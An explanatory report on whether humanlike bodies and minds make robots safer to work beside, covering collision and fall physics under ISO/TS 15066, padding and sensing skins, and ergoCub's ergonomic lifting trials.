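# Do humanlike bodies and minds make robots safer and more trustworthy to work beside?

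## What is claimed for humanlike robots, and what would count as evidence?

A humanoid is a robot with a head, torso and arms arranged like a person's, usually with two legs. For two decades or more, engineers used humanoids mainly to test walking and grasping. That has changed quickly, and makers now aim them at factories, hospitals and homes. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, counted more than 160 models from over 120 companies. Humanoids are still a small minority of robots. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, report a stock of around five million industrial robots and a forecast that some 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026.

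Many of the people who build and study humanoids argue that a robot that looks, moves or thinks somewhat like its human partner will be safer to work beside and easier to trust. Some add that the robot needs a human model, meaning an internal representation of a person's body, likely movements, goals or beliefs. Each of these claims could be true even if the others are false. They have become pressing because robots have gradually lost the protections that used to keep people out of their way.

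### How robots came out from behind the fence

For most of their history, industrial robots worked in guarded cells. *Safety of Industrial Robots* (Fryman and Matthias, 2012) describes machines completely separated from people while in operation. A fence protects people by keeping them away from the robot, however fast or heavy its arm, so the robot doesn't need to detect them. But if the barrier fails, a worker who walks into the arm's path is hit with the full force of a robot that hasn't detected them, as the trade magazine DEMM points out in *Developments in collaborative robot technology improve workplace safety*.

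A cobot is an industrial arm designed or limited so that people can work near it without a fence. DEMM dates the first installation to 2008, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued guidance for such robots in 2016. The German Social Accident Insurance, DGUV, describes a typical job in *Collaborative robots (COBOTS)*: the robot lifts and holds a heavy workpiece while a worker welds light iron hooks to it. With no guard between them, other technical measures must continually identify the risk of collision and keep it low, and DGUV adds that some risk remains. Protection now depends on sensors, software and force limits that work all the time, and on what the arm is holding. The cobot maker Universal Robots wrote in *New ISO Technical Specification Is Another Positive Step* that "a robot in itself is never safe," because the same arm may carry a blow torch one day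 and a soft suction cup the next.

A cobot bolted to a bench has a known reach, and an assessor can study that one workplace. A mobile robot's reach moves with it. In a hospital corridor or a kitchen, the robot also encounters patients, visitors and children, who have had no training and follow no work procedure.

Walking on two legs also removes the protection of a simple stop. A fixed arm with holding brakes or a robot on a broad wheeled base stays where it is when its power is cut. This is a safe state, a condition the robot can enter and hold without endangering anyone. Prather and Keller propose levels of mobility based on this difference. The lower levels cover robots fixed to the ground and mobile robots whose centre of mass always stays above the area enclosed by their points of contact with the floor. The higher levels cover robots that stay upright only under active control, then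 robots that also step or jump, and finally robots that can grip handrails or climb. A typical humanoid belongs to the stepping group. Because it needs active control to stay upright, the emergency stop that makes an ordinary industrial arm harmless may make the humanoid fall on someone standing next to it. The average machine in their database is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg.

Humanoid robots work without a safety fence or a fixed workplace, and they often can't be switched off safely. Human-likeness would have to add a good deal of safety to make up for this.

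### The argument in its parts

The oldest and least psychological claim is that a robot with human height and reach can use buildings and tools designed for people. In *Humanoid Factors*, a framework for designing humanoids that share space with people, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) point to doors, stairs, furniture and tools, and argue that human scale lets general-purpose robots work in existing buildings without extensive retrofitting. They also expect it to help humanoids collaborate "more naturally and safely with people". That claim needs separate evidence, because a robot that fits through a door may still be dangerous to people nearby.

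People disagree about whether the fit is even efficient. The essay *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots* (2025), from the University of Southern California, argues that a human shape is almost never the best form for a task. A machine built for one job needs fewer powered joints, which makes it easier to control and balance. On this view, the appeal of humanoids is psychological. Defenders can reply that a building contains many jobs and doesn't have room for a dozen specialised machines. That is a fair point about versatility, but it doesn't answer the objection about control.

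A related argument, made by Liu and colleagues, is that a robot with a human shape can learn from the many recordings of people doing things, which are of little use to most other machines. The robot maker Figure likewise says its Figure 03 can "learn directly from people". This is an argument about capability. A robot that learns to carry a tray by watching waiters does not thereby learn how much force is acceptable if it bumps into someone.

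The popular case for humanoids is mostly about capability. *Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a critical paper by twelve robotics and ethics researchers, lists the reasons advocates give for preferring humanoids to other robots: they suit human workplaces, they are general-purpose, and they open the next stage of the global race in AI. Safety is not on the list. Arguments for it depend on claims about how people and robots understand each other.

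One claim is that humanlike robots let people rely on existing habits. People routinely anticipate each other's actions from a glance, a turn of the shoulders or a reaching hand, and a robot that gives the same cues might let them go on doing so. In a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments on humanlike robots, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch identified two assumptions behind such designs: that people can apply to a robot what they know from dealing with each other, and that familiarity makes a robot easier to accept and trust. *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots* (Sartore, Elobaid and colleagues, 2026) starts from something close to the first assumption, that a human-like form "enables more natural physical interaction". The paper presents ergoCub, a humanoid developed at the Italian Institute of Technology to lift loads together with a person.

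The habit helps only when a cue means the same thing in a robot as in a person. Liu and colleagues recommend placing cameras at roughly human eye height on a neck that can turn, so that a glance shows where the robot's sensors point. If the cameras are in the chest and the face is only decorative, a worker may wrongly conclude from the face that the robot has detected her. Liu and colleagues also warn that humanlike cues lead people to expect social competence the robot may lack.

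The claim about cognition has two versions, which are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "embodied cognition". For Sartore and colleagues, it means that bodies and cognitive abilities become adapted to their environment. They combine it with "shared intelligence", the ability to coordinate actions through internal representations of others, and call the result "shared embodied intelligence", in which a robot's body and control both take account of its partner. In practice, ergoCub's human model treats the person as rigid segments linked by joints. Engineers set it up with the partner's height and weight, and wearable sensors then update the estimates of posture and joint load as the robot and person lift together. The model estimates strain on the spine, but it does not represent what the person wants or believes, and it does not predict their next movement.

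Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025), in *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, make the most ambitious form of the cognitive claim. They take embodied cognition to mean that thinking develops through two-way interaction between a body and the world. A robot should therefore start with minimal abilities, like an infant, and build up its own experience under human teachers, instead of absorbing other people's experience from large datasets. They argue that if its cognitive architecture is equivalent to a human one, people will more easily understand its reasons, including the reasons for its mistakes, and will be more likely to find its behaviour trustworthy. Theirs is an opinion paper, and they estimate that such robots are decades from practical use.

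The two versions require different machines. A robot can have a detailed model of a person without reasoning like a human or looking like one. For example, a pair of arms on a wheeled cart could run software much like ergoCub's.

Humanlike robots are also said to feel more familiar. *Industrial Collaborative Robotics, Humanoid Cobots, and Social Embodiment* suggests that giving cobots a social presence could improve trust, acceptance and task performance. "We're really trying to make it feel safe in your house," a designer of the home humanoid NEO says in eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, explaining that the aim is something more like a couch than a refrigerator. A couch is familiar without being humanlike, so it is not obvious that a robot's human shape is what makes it feel familiar.

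### Kinds of human-likeness

Researchers do not agree on what a humanoid is. The classification chapter of Prather and Keller leaves the word undefined, on the grounds that requiring any single feature excludes too much and any looser rule admits almost everything. Liu and colleagues define a humanoid as a robot with a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms with dexterous hands, and two legs, and they state that a realistic face is unnecessary. For judging claims about safety and trust, asking in which respects a robot resembles a person is more useful than asking whether it is a humanoid.

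Shape covers the body plan, hands, face and skin. Lemaignan and colleagues grade humanoids by four features, nearly all of which belong here (surface appearance, limbs and torso, facial features, and means of locomotion). Movement is separate from shape, since a bare industrial arm can reach for a cup along the smooth path a human hand would take. Communication includes speech, gaze, gesture and facial expression, such as the simplified faces that ergoCub shows on a screen to signal how much strain its partner is under. Description is what people are told about the robot. A supervisor who introduces a machine as "Sam, who has joined the night shift" makes it more humanlike in this sense without changing the machine itself. Cognition is how the robot learns and reasons, and this is where Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso want robots to resemble humans.

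A robot can score high on one of these and low on the rest, so a result about one does not apply to the others. If people anticipate an arm better when it moves like a human arm, that does not show that giving the robot a face would help.

### Safety, perceived safety, trust and trustworthiness

Suppose a hospital uses a delivery robot with a round face and a soft voice. In its first month, it stops within half a metre when someone steps in front of it. Then its brakes wear and it needs two metres to stop, although its face and voice haven't changed.

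Safety depends on how likely the robot is to hurt someone and how badly, so the robot became less safe when its brakes wore down. Perceived safety is how safe people feel near the robot, and it has not changed because the nurses cannot see or hear any difference. Trust is their willingness to rely on the robot, which they show by crossing its path without looking up. Trustworthiness is whether the robot merits that reliance, and it no longer does. If the robot had detected the fault and stopped, it would have been safe again but still not trustworthy, because nobody could have relied on it to bring the linen.

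Prather and Keller report that in a survey with fifty responses from specialists and laypeople, the most common view was that a humanlike appearance makes people overestimate what current robots can do, including how safe it is to stand near one. They add that people who feel too familiar with a robot are less likely to take proper care. If so, a design that raises perceived safety can lower actual safety. Fifty opinions don't establish how often this happens, but they are a reason not to use comfort ratings in place of injury rates.

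The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the robot is at its task. Lemaignan and colleagues fear that humanoids work against this, because gaze and tone of voice can lead people to trust a robot before it has proved reliable. They write that this would produce "trust-inducing rather than trustworthy machines".

### The comparison that matters

To show that human-likeness helps, a study has to compare a humanlike robot with a less humanlike robot doing the same task. A comparison with no robot can only show whether the robot helps. In the main lifting experiment by Sartore and colleagues, the load on a person's lower back was lower with ergoCub's help than without it. A wheeled lifting aid that shared the weight might have reduced the load as much. The experiment therefore supports using a robot for that job but doesn't show what the human shape contributed.

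The two robots should also differ only in the feature being tested. The Robot Report describes NEO as weighing about 30 kg, with a soft polymer body and a drive designed to yield on contact. If NEO proved gentler than a steel arm three times its weight, the obvious explanation would be its low mass and padding, which a designer can give to a robot of any shape.

| Claim | Fair comparison | What to measure |
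|---|---|---|
| A human shape suits human spaces, and safely | A wheeled, four-legged or fixed robot in the same building, counting the cost of any alterations | Tasks completed; collisions, falls and near misses per hour |
| People can apply habits learned from each other | The same robot without the humanlike cue, or with lights or arrows in its place | How early and how often people correctly guess its next action |
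| A human model improves coordination | The same robot with the model switched off | Contact forces, distances and physical strain, including when the person does something unexpected |
| Familiarity produces trust that people can afford to act on | A less humanlike robot of equal reliability | Whether reliance falls when reliability falls |

Questionnaires belong in the last row only as a supplement, because a person can report high trust and still keep a hand near the stop button. The length of the test also matters. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about one every fourteen minutes, so a ten-minute demonstration could easily pass without an error and leave its audience too confident in the robot.

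To show that a humanoid is the safer choice for a job, a study must compare it with the alternatives, even when none is obvious. A robot that has to climb a narrow stair, open a door at the top and carry a tray through it may need something close to a human body, but the alternatives still include a four-legged robot with an arm, or a lift and an automatic door.

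## Does a humanlike body make collisions and falls less dangerous?

When a robot and a person collide, the severity of the injury depends on the mass that hits the person, its speed, the contact area, and whether the person can move away. People are fairly gentle to bump into because they are soft on the outside and springy at the joints. Most humanoids have a human shape but lack both of these properties.

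*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 risky events involving humanoids and people from research papers, industrial reports and online videos. The most common kind was a robot falling onto a person (18 events). Others included strikes by an arm or torso (15), pinching or crushing during a handover (12), and kicks from a swinging leg (10). The collection covers only events that people wrote up or filmed, so the counts can't give an accident rate. They do show that humanoids can endanger people by falling or kicking, as well as through the blows and pinches familiar from robot arms.

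### The arithmetic of a collision

ISO/TS 15066, the guidance ISO issued for cobots in 2016, treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) set out the derivation in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. A robot of mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H, and the flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. On contact, the robot slows and the body part speeds up until they are moving at the same speed. At that instant, the flesh is most compressed and the force is highest.

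The energy of motion lost by then is ½μv², where μ is the combined mass of the pair:

μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

The spring now holds that energy, and a spring pushing back with force F holds F²/2k. Setting the two amounts equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within a limit F:

v = F / √(μk)

In these formulas, m_R is the effective mass, the mass a person feels when a moving part of the robot strikes them. An arm's effective mass is less than its full mass because the parts near the base barely move. The standard's estimate is m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the mass of the moving parts and m_L is the payload. An arm with 8 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg tool therefore has an estimated effective mass of 5 kg.

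*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the standard's values for each part of the body. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a force limit of 140 N for sustained contact, which doubles to 280 N for contact that lasts less than half a second. For the 5 kg arm, μ is 4.4 kg and the speed limit is about 0.84 m/s. For a 60 kg robot walking into someone, μ is 24 kg and the limit drops to about 0.36 m/s, roughly a quarter of normal walking speed.

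The walking figure stretches a model meant for arms. ISO restricts the document to industrial robot systems, although it allows that the principles may be useful elsewhere. Halving the mass makes little sense when the whole body moves forward at once, so the calculation uses all 60 kg. (Halving it would raise the limit only to 0.43 m/s.)

The formula also covers the collision only up to the moment of peak force. At that moment, the arm and the chest are moving together at 11 per cent of the arm's original speed, while the walking robot and the chest are moving together at 60 per cent of the robot's. Zanella and colleagues warn that a heavy robot's remaining energy can cause further motion after the impact. A push that doesn't injure the chest could still knock a frail patient over.

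The danger also depends on where the robot hits the person and how freely the person can recoil. The speeds below follow from the same formula and the standard's body values.

| Contact | Effective robot mass | Force limit used | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm against a chest that can recoil | 5 kg | 280 N | 0.84 m/s |
| Walking body against a chest that can recoil | 60 kg | 280 N | 0.36 m/s |
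| Arm against a hand that can recoil | 5 kg | 280 N | 1.40 m/s |
| Arm against a hand pinned to a bench | 5 kg | 140 N | 0.23 m/s |
| Arm against a face | 5 kg | 65 N | 0.16 m/s |

The robot's permitted speed is about a sixth as high when the person's hand is pinned as when it is free to move. The standard accounts for trapping only by lowering the force limit. Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should also treat the trapped body part as immovable, as the figure for the pinned hand does. The low speed limit for the face is a problem for a robot of human height, because its arms swing at the level of people's heads.

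These limits mark the onset of pain. According to Zanella and colleagues, they come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. A robot that slightly exceeds the limits will probably hurt someone without injuring them, so the limits are cautious for a fit worker. They are less reassuring for a child or a patient with brittle bones. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that works with the country's accident insurers, calls the limits preliminary and warns that testers who adopt new ones must also replace the old stiffness values.

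Makers publish few impact measurements for humanoids, and one set comes from a plaintiff's disputed claims in a lawsuit. *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at Figure, sued the company in November 2025. According to Futurism, Gruendel alleges that the Figure 02 humanoid moved at "super-human speed" in tests and produced impacts "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". A 5 kg arm would have to hit a forehead at about 4.4 m/s to reach twenty times the standard's sustained limit for that spot. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*.

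### What a fall adds

A robot 1.5 m tall and weighing 56.7 kg would release about 420 J (56.7 × 9.81 × 0.75) if it toppled like a uniform rod hinged at the feet, with no motors resisting, because its centre of mass would fall 0.75 m. All of that energy would go into rotation about the feet, so the top of the robot would hit the floor at √(3gL), or about 6.6 m/s, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. By comparison, the 60 kg robot walking at its limit of 0.36 m/s has about 4 J of kinetic energy.

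A toppling robot usually reaches a standing bystander before it reaches the floor. If she is 75 cm away, its head hits her at about chest height, when it has tilted by 30 degrees and is moving at 2.4 m/s. The effective mass at the top of a falling rod is one third of the rod's total mass, here 19 kg. For that mass, the contact formula gives a limit of 0.49 m/s, so the robot is moving at about five times the limit. It would hit a small child, or someone lying on the floor, at closer to the speed at which it hits the floor.

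Prather and Keller warn that a two-legged robot that fails badly may slump and trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person under its weight. The average humanoid in their database weighs about 650 N. A quarter of that weight resting on someone's chest would exceed the 140 N limit for sustained force.

Unlike the rod, a real robot can bend its knees or step, and a controlled kneel can lower it part of the way before it topples. But the rod shows why human proportions are a poor starting point. The energy of a fall grows with the robot's weight and the height of its centre of mass. A robot with a high centre of mass over small feet also tips over at a smaller angle. With 12 cm of foot in front of the ankle and a centre of mass 75 cm up, a rigid robot passes the point of balance at about 9 degrees of tilt. A robot with a wheeled base that reaches 30 cm forward and a centre of mass 40 cm up doesn't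 reach that point until about 37 degrees. Height does give the robot a little more time, since tall things topple more slowly, which is why a broom is easier than a pencil to balance on a palm.

Standing comfortably beside a waist-high humanoid can give people a misleading impression of how safe a full-sized one is. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by eight, and its energy by at least as much. The energy of a fall increases sixteenfold, because the centre of mass also starts twice as high.

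### The case against legs

Brooks also objects to how today's humanoids stay upright. Human legs are springy because tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next, and a mechanical walker can even walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Current humanoids have stiff legs and powerful electric motors. When the robot begins to lose its balance, the motors add energy to swing the legs into place. If the recovery works, the feet push the excess energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the legs are moving fast with nothing to push against, and they hit whatever is in the way. A reader of the essay suggested that the robot cut its motors as soon as it detects the fall. Brooks replied that the limbs are already moving at speed by then, "like an axe falling on you".

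He advises people to stay at least 3 m from a full-sized walking robot. The rod supports a distance of roughly that size, since a 1.5 m robot can hit someone 1.5 m away by toppling on the spot, and someone further away if it stumbles first. But the advice rules out nearly all the work people want humanoids to do, such as helping someone out of bed.

David Brandt, chief technology officer of Universal Robots, reaches a similar conclusion in the company's *Beyond human imitation*. He uses the machinery standard ISO 13849, which grades safety functions from a to e by how rarely they may fail dangerously, to judge how reliable the function that keeps a robot upright would have to be. He considers how badly a falling robot could hurt someone, how often people are near it, and whether they could get out of the way. He notes that they often couldn't, for instance if the robot is behind them. He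 concludes that a controlled workplace needs at least level c, and a setting with children or stairs needs level e, the highest.

He allows that a falling robot of 30 kg or more might do little harm in a controlled workplace, where workers wear protective footwear and there are no children or stairs. This assumption looks generous to humanoids, because safety boots protect the toes, but a robot that topples onto a worker from behind will land on their back or head.

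Both critics have a commercial interest in the question. Universal Robots makes cobot arms that compete with humanoids for factory work, and Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots. Those interests are a reason to check their argument, but the physics is sound. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* is nearly the same text by Brandt, so it isn't independent support.

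Brooks does not oppose humanoids in general. His earlier company, Rethink Robotics, sold factories thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, which he calls humanoids. He expects the word to eventually include robots with wheels for feet, and Prather and Keller already count wheeled bases among the ways humanoids move. A wide wheeled base with batteries mounted low removes most of the fall hazard and keeps the arms, head and reach, but the robot can't handle stairs or high thresholds. A robot that balances on two wheels can still fall because it needs power to stay upright.

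Makers of walking robots answer that balance is improving and that the danger is manageable in the meantime. A commenter writing for Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged Digit, explained under Brooks's essay that older versions had fibreglass springs in the legs and that motors can now imitate the springiness. The commenter added that keeping robots in a separate work area is an accepted practice, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave it. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, advised readers not to expect one that soon. A humanoid in a separate work area may be a good industrial robot, but the separation keeps people safe there, rather than the robot's shape.

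### Teaching a robot to fall

Some engineers assume humanoids will fall and try to soften the impact. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to detect when a Unitree G1 humanoid can no longer recover its balance. A separate control program, trained on simulated falls, then takes over to soften the landing. Compared with an unprotected fall, this system cut the peak contact force by 68.3 per cent and avoided nearly all collisions involving fragile parts.

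Meng and colleagues trained the robot to land on its sturdy parts by penalising blows to some parts more than others. A blow to the head or hands had a weight of 1,000, a blow to the shins or shoulders 1, and a blow to the torso, thighs or elbows 0.5. The penalties don't cover hitting a person underneath, and the program couldn't avoid one anyway, because its only inputs are the robot's own tilt, rotation and joint positions. Hitting the floor with less force may well mean a gentler blow to a bystander, but a robot that rolls to spread the impact might also roll into someone. Any warning would also be short, because the training labels a fall as certain only in the last 100 milliseconds before impact, which is less time than a person needs to react to a shout.

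Copying the way people fall doesn't solve the problem. People protect the head by landing on an arm or a leg, which can heal if it's injured. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a commercial robot can't spare any part this way, since a broken wrist or knee takes it out of service. Its rigid metal also absorbs little of the shock. An owner therefore has good reason to want a robot that protects itself when it falls, and in a crowded ward that may conflict with protecting the person beside it. A designer could train a robot to fall away from people, if it knew where they were and still had enough control to choose a direction.

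### Lighter and softer bodies

Many humanoid makers have responded by reducing weight. A 30 kg robot as tall as the rod in the example would release about 220 J in a fall instead of 420 J. Its head would still land at 6.6 m/s, because fall speed depends on height, not mass. The gain is smaller in a walking collision, where going from 60 kg to 30 kg raises the speed limit at the chest from 0.36 to 0.43 m/s, since the person's 40 kg already accounts for much of the combined mass. Low weight helps most in the robot's arms, where a person who is struck feels only a few kilograms to begin with.

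A humanoid's arm may be less dangerous in a collision than the arms of some cobots. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) puts the moving mass of two widely used arms, the UR10e and the KUKA iiwa, at about 30 and 20 kg, and gives permitted speeds of 0.26 and 0.32 m/s for contact with a hand. Those speeds apply to a hand that can't recoil. A slim humanoid arm might weigh much less, but a slim arm mounted on a post might too.

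Effective mass also changes with posture. An arm stretched straight out is hard to push back along its length but easy to swing sideways. The standard's halving rule ignores this. Zanella and colleagues report that the rule is often too cautious, but that in some poses it underestimates the mass a person would feel. A robot with spare joints can take a pose that reduces its effective mass in the direction of a likely collision. Humanlike arms usually have a spare joint, but so do many industrial arms.

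Extra joints add hazards. A hand can get caught in any elbow, knee or finger that folds, and the low speed limit for a pinned hand in the table then applies. Brandt argues that more joints also make a robot less reliable, comparing a humanoid with around 200 independent movements to an industrial arm with six. Many current humanoids have far fewer than 200 (the G1 in the falling experiments has 29 controlled joints), but the argument still holds. If each joint has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a shift and the robot needs all of them, a six-jointed arm finishes 99.4 per cent of shifts without a fault and a 29-jointed humanoid about 97 per cent. Such a fault usually stops a fixed arm, but in a humanoid's leg it can cause a fall.

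Flexible joints also reduce the force of a blow. When a motor drives a limb through gears, its resistance to being pushed is multiplied by the square of the gear ratio, so even a small motor can make the limb feel very heavy. A spring or a yielding drive between motor and limb lets the limb give way before the motor has to move. The home humanoid NEO uses a drive of this kind. Software can have some of the same effect. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. In simulation, it let two robot arms, neither of them humanoid, move faster within the standard's limits. But software can act only as quickly as the sensors and motors allow, so the arm's real mass still governs the first few milliseconds of a hard collision.

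Padding is simpler. In the two-mass model, it acts as a second spring in line with the flesh, which lowers the overall stiffness. A pad as soft as the chest would raise the permitted speed for chest impacts by about 40 per cent. The same pad would multiply the permitted speed by more than two and a half for the forehead, which the standard treats as six times stiffer than the chest, as long as the pad didn't squash flat. Padding also spreads the load over a larger area. But Prather and Keller found only two makers, 1X and Clone, whose humanoids do not have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

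Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, padded a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft to the touch but stiffens under a sudden blow and absorbs its energy. They simulated 1,300 falls to find which parts of the robot hit the ground, and put the thickest padding there. The robot broke after one or two hard falls without padding, but got up from more than thirty with it. The padding reduced the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals (MPa) when the robot was pushed over, and the peak pressure on a punching bag from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa when the robot's arm struck it.

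Several of the researchers work for EngineAI, a humanoid maker, and the test didn't measure human injury. Zanella and colleagues say the standard's force limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, so 280 N on the chest corresponds to 2.8 MPa. Even with padding, the arm produced nearly three times that pressure on the bag. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a bag differs from a chest and the pressure film records peaks over tiny areas. It suggests that padding can protect the robot and still leave a person with a painful blow.

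### Skin that can feel

Soft covering works even when the robot doesn't detect contact. A sense of touch lets the robot respond, and some developers have covered the whole body with sensors. *Sensitive robots are safer* (2019), from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), describes one such robot, H-1. It has 1,260 hexagonal cells, each about the size of a two-euro coin, on its upper body, arms, legs and the soles of its feet. The cells contain more than 13,000 sensors for contact, acceleration, proximity and temperature.

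So many sensors would normally overload the robot's computer. The TUM team, led by Gordon Cheng, used an approach based on human nerves. Each cell sends data only when its reading changes, much as a person stops noticing a hat until the wind lifts it. This cuts the processing by up to 90 per cent. If some cells fail, the rest keep working.

TUM writes that H-1 can safely hug a person. Touch sensing suits a hug because the contact is slow, covers many places at once and lasts long enough for the robot to adjust its grip. But when a 5 kg arm suddenly hits a chest, the force in the two-mass model peaks about 20 milliseconds after contact, so a robot that reacts only when it feels the touch has almost no time to reduce that first peak. It can still stop pushing afterwards, which matters a great deal to someone pinned against a wall. TUM's announcement gives no contact forces for the hug and no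 reaction time for an unexpected touch.

Sensing a person before contact would relax the time limit. The Italian company Generative Bionics says its humanoid Gene.01 can do this. The robot grew out of work at the Italian Institute of Technology, where engineers also developed ergoCub. New Atlas' *Generative Bionics' smart robot skin prevents collisions* describes a network of sensors from torso to limbs that registers touch, temperature, proximity and force, so that the robot can adjust its movement as someone approaches. A worker can also teach the robot how hard to grip by guiding its arm through a task. Generative Bionics describes the skin as "designed for safe human collaboration", which states its intended purpose.

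Humanoid.guide's *Generative Bionics details Gene.01 smart skin humanoid* notes that little is public about the skin's range, delay, resolution or safety certification, which makes the claim hard to judge. Range and delay determine whether the skin can prevent a collision. If a person's hand and the robot's arm approach each other at a combined 2 m/s, skin that detects the hand at 10 cm leaves the robot 50 milliseconds to process the signal and stop the arm, while skin that detects it at 30 cm leaves 150. A useful test would measure speed and force at contact for approaches from different directions, with the skin on and off.

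A falling robot may detect exactly whom it is about to land on but be unable to respond because it has lost its footing. Touch sensing therefore helps most on a robot that is already stable, and such a robot can have any shape. Cheng's team designed its skin to work with "all kinds of robots", and the 2022 experiments with protective soft skins used ordinary industrial arms.

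## Does designing a robot around a model of the human body protect its partner?

Physical work harms people slowly, through years of bending and lifting, as well as suddenly, through collisions and falls. A robot that shares the lifting could reduce the gradual harm, and the designers of ergoCub chose its limb lengths and control software with that aim. Sartore and colleagues developed the robot at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) with INAIL, Italy's national workplace accident insurer, which funded the study. They posted the study as a preprint in May 2026, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it that July.

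### Choosing the limb lengths

The designers started from an older humanoid, iCub3, and simplified its body into spheres, cylinders and boxes. Lengthening a limb also changes its mass and its resistance to turning, so they expressed both as functions of length. They modelled the person as a skeleton with 34 joints, then connected the two bodies through a load both hold. In the combined model, the robot's proportions affect where and how it can hold the load, which in turn affects the person's posture and effort.

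A computer then searched for the best limb lengths, along with the best postures for both partners at several load heights. It looked for the lowest value of

10⁵ ‖τ_R‖² + 10¹⁰ ‖τ_H‖² + 1/h²

Here τ_R and τ_H are the torques (turning efforts) at the robot's joints and the person's joints, and h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. The person's torques count 100,000 times as much as the robot's. The last term favours a high centre of mass, which the designers expected to make walking more robust. With torques in newton metres (Nm) and height in metres, that term is much smaller than the others, so the need to reach high loads may have done more to make the robot tall.

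The search produced two candidate designs, one for loads between 0.8 and 1.2 m from the floor and one for loads up to 1.5 m. The second put less torque on the modelled person's back at nearly every height, so the team built it, reusing iCub3's motors and lengthening the limbs with metal extenders. The new robot is about 25 cm taller than iCub3 and 4 kg heavier.

This method can improve a humanoid design, but it can't show that a humanoid is the best choice. The search kept iCub3's arrangement of joints and changed only the lengths, which ruled out alternatives such as a pair of arms on a wheeled column. Optimising for both partners also doesn't necessarily help the human. *Optimization of Humanoid Robot Designs for Human-Robot Ergonomic Payload Lifting* (Sartore, Rapetti and Pucci, 2022), a forerunner of the study, reports a design that reached more heights and used less energy, but the person's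 effort stayed about the same.

### Following the person's hands

During a lift, the person wears motion sensors on the arms and legs, trackers on the hands, feet and waist, and shoes that measure the force on the soles. Software first finds the joint angles that best fit the readings, then calculates the most probable torque at each joint, given the readings and the equations of motion. The designers were most interested in L5-S1, the joint at the base of the spine, which is vulnerable to high compression during lifting.

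The robot's own movement follows a simpler rule. Engineers calculate one pose for the bottom of the lift and one for the top, and the robot moves between them at a speed set by

ż_R = k(z_H − z_R)

where z_H and z_R are the heights of the person's and the robot's hands, ż_R is the desired vertical speed of the robot's hands, and k sets how strongly the robot reacts. When the person's hands rise above the robot's, the robot lifts. Because it reacts to the difference in height instead of predicting movement, it always lags a little behind a moving partner. The average gap in the trials was 8.4 mm, and the largest gap in each trial averaged 34 mm. The robot stopped following when the person's hands went below 0.8 m or above 1.2 m.

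The estimate of back strain controls the face on the robot's screen but does not directly affect its arms. If a worker twists awkwardly while her hands are at a permitted height, the face can show that she is under stress, but the arms keep following her hands. The human model does help the controller calculate how hard the robot's motors should push, because the calculation includes both bodies and the load.

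### What the lifting trials show

One person, 173 cm tall and weighing 65 kg, lifted three loads alone and with the robot. Sartore and colleagues report the peak torque at the base of the spine.

| Load | Alone | With ergoCub | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 43.95 Nm | 24.88 Nm | 43% |
| 1 kg | 50.66 Nm | 25.77 Nm | 49% |
| 2 kg | 44.88 Nm | 31.82 Nm | 29% |

Every comparison shows a large reduction. But when the person lifted alone, the peak was 5.8 Nm higher with 1 kg than with 2 kg. A second kilogram held half a metre in front of the spine should have added about 5 Nm. Some other difference between the lifts, perhaps in speed or posture, must have changed the peak by more than 10 Nm, and the robot's apparent benefit at 2 kg was only 13 Nm.

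Sharing the weight can't explain much of the reduction either. At half a metre, a robot that took all the added weight would save its partner about 5 Nm with 1 kg and 10 Nm with 2 kg, but the peaks fell by 25 and 13 Nm. With the empty container there was no added weight to share, yet the peak fell by 19 Nm. The container would have had to weigh nearly 4 kg to account for that.

Most of the torque in such light lifts comes from the person's own upper body. In a 65 kg person, roughly 35 kg lies above the base of the spine, and moving the centre of that mass back by 5 or 6 cm cuts the torque by 19 Nm. The person may have stood more upright with the robot, moved more smoothly, or rested some of the weight of their arms on the load. All of these would be benefits if they lasted, but one person's peak torques can't show which of them occurred or whether a humanoid robot was needed to produce them.

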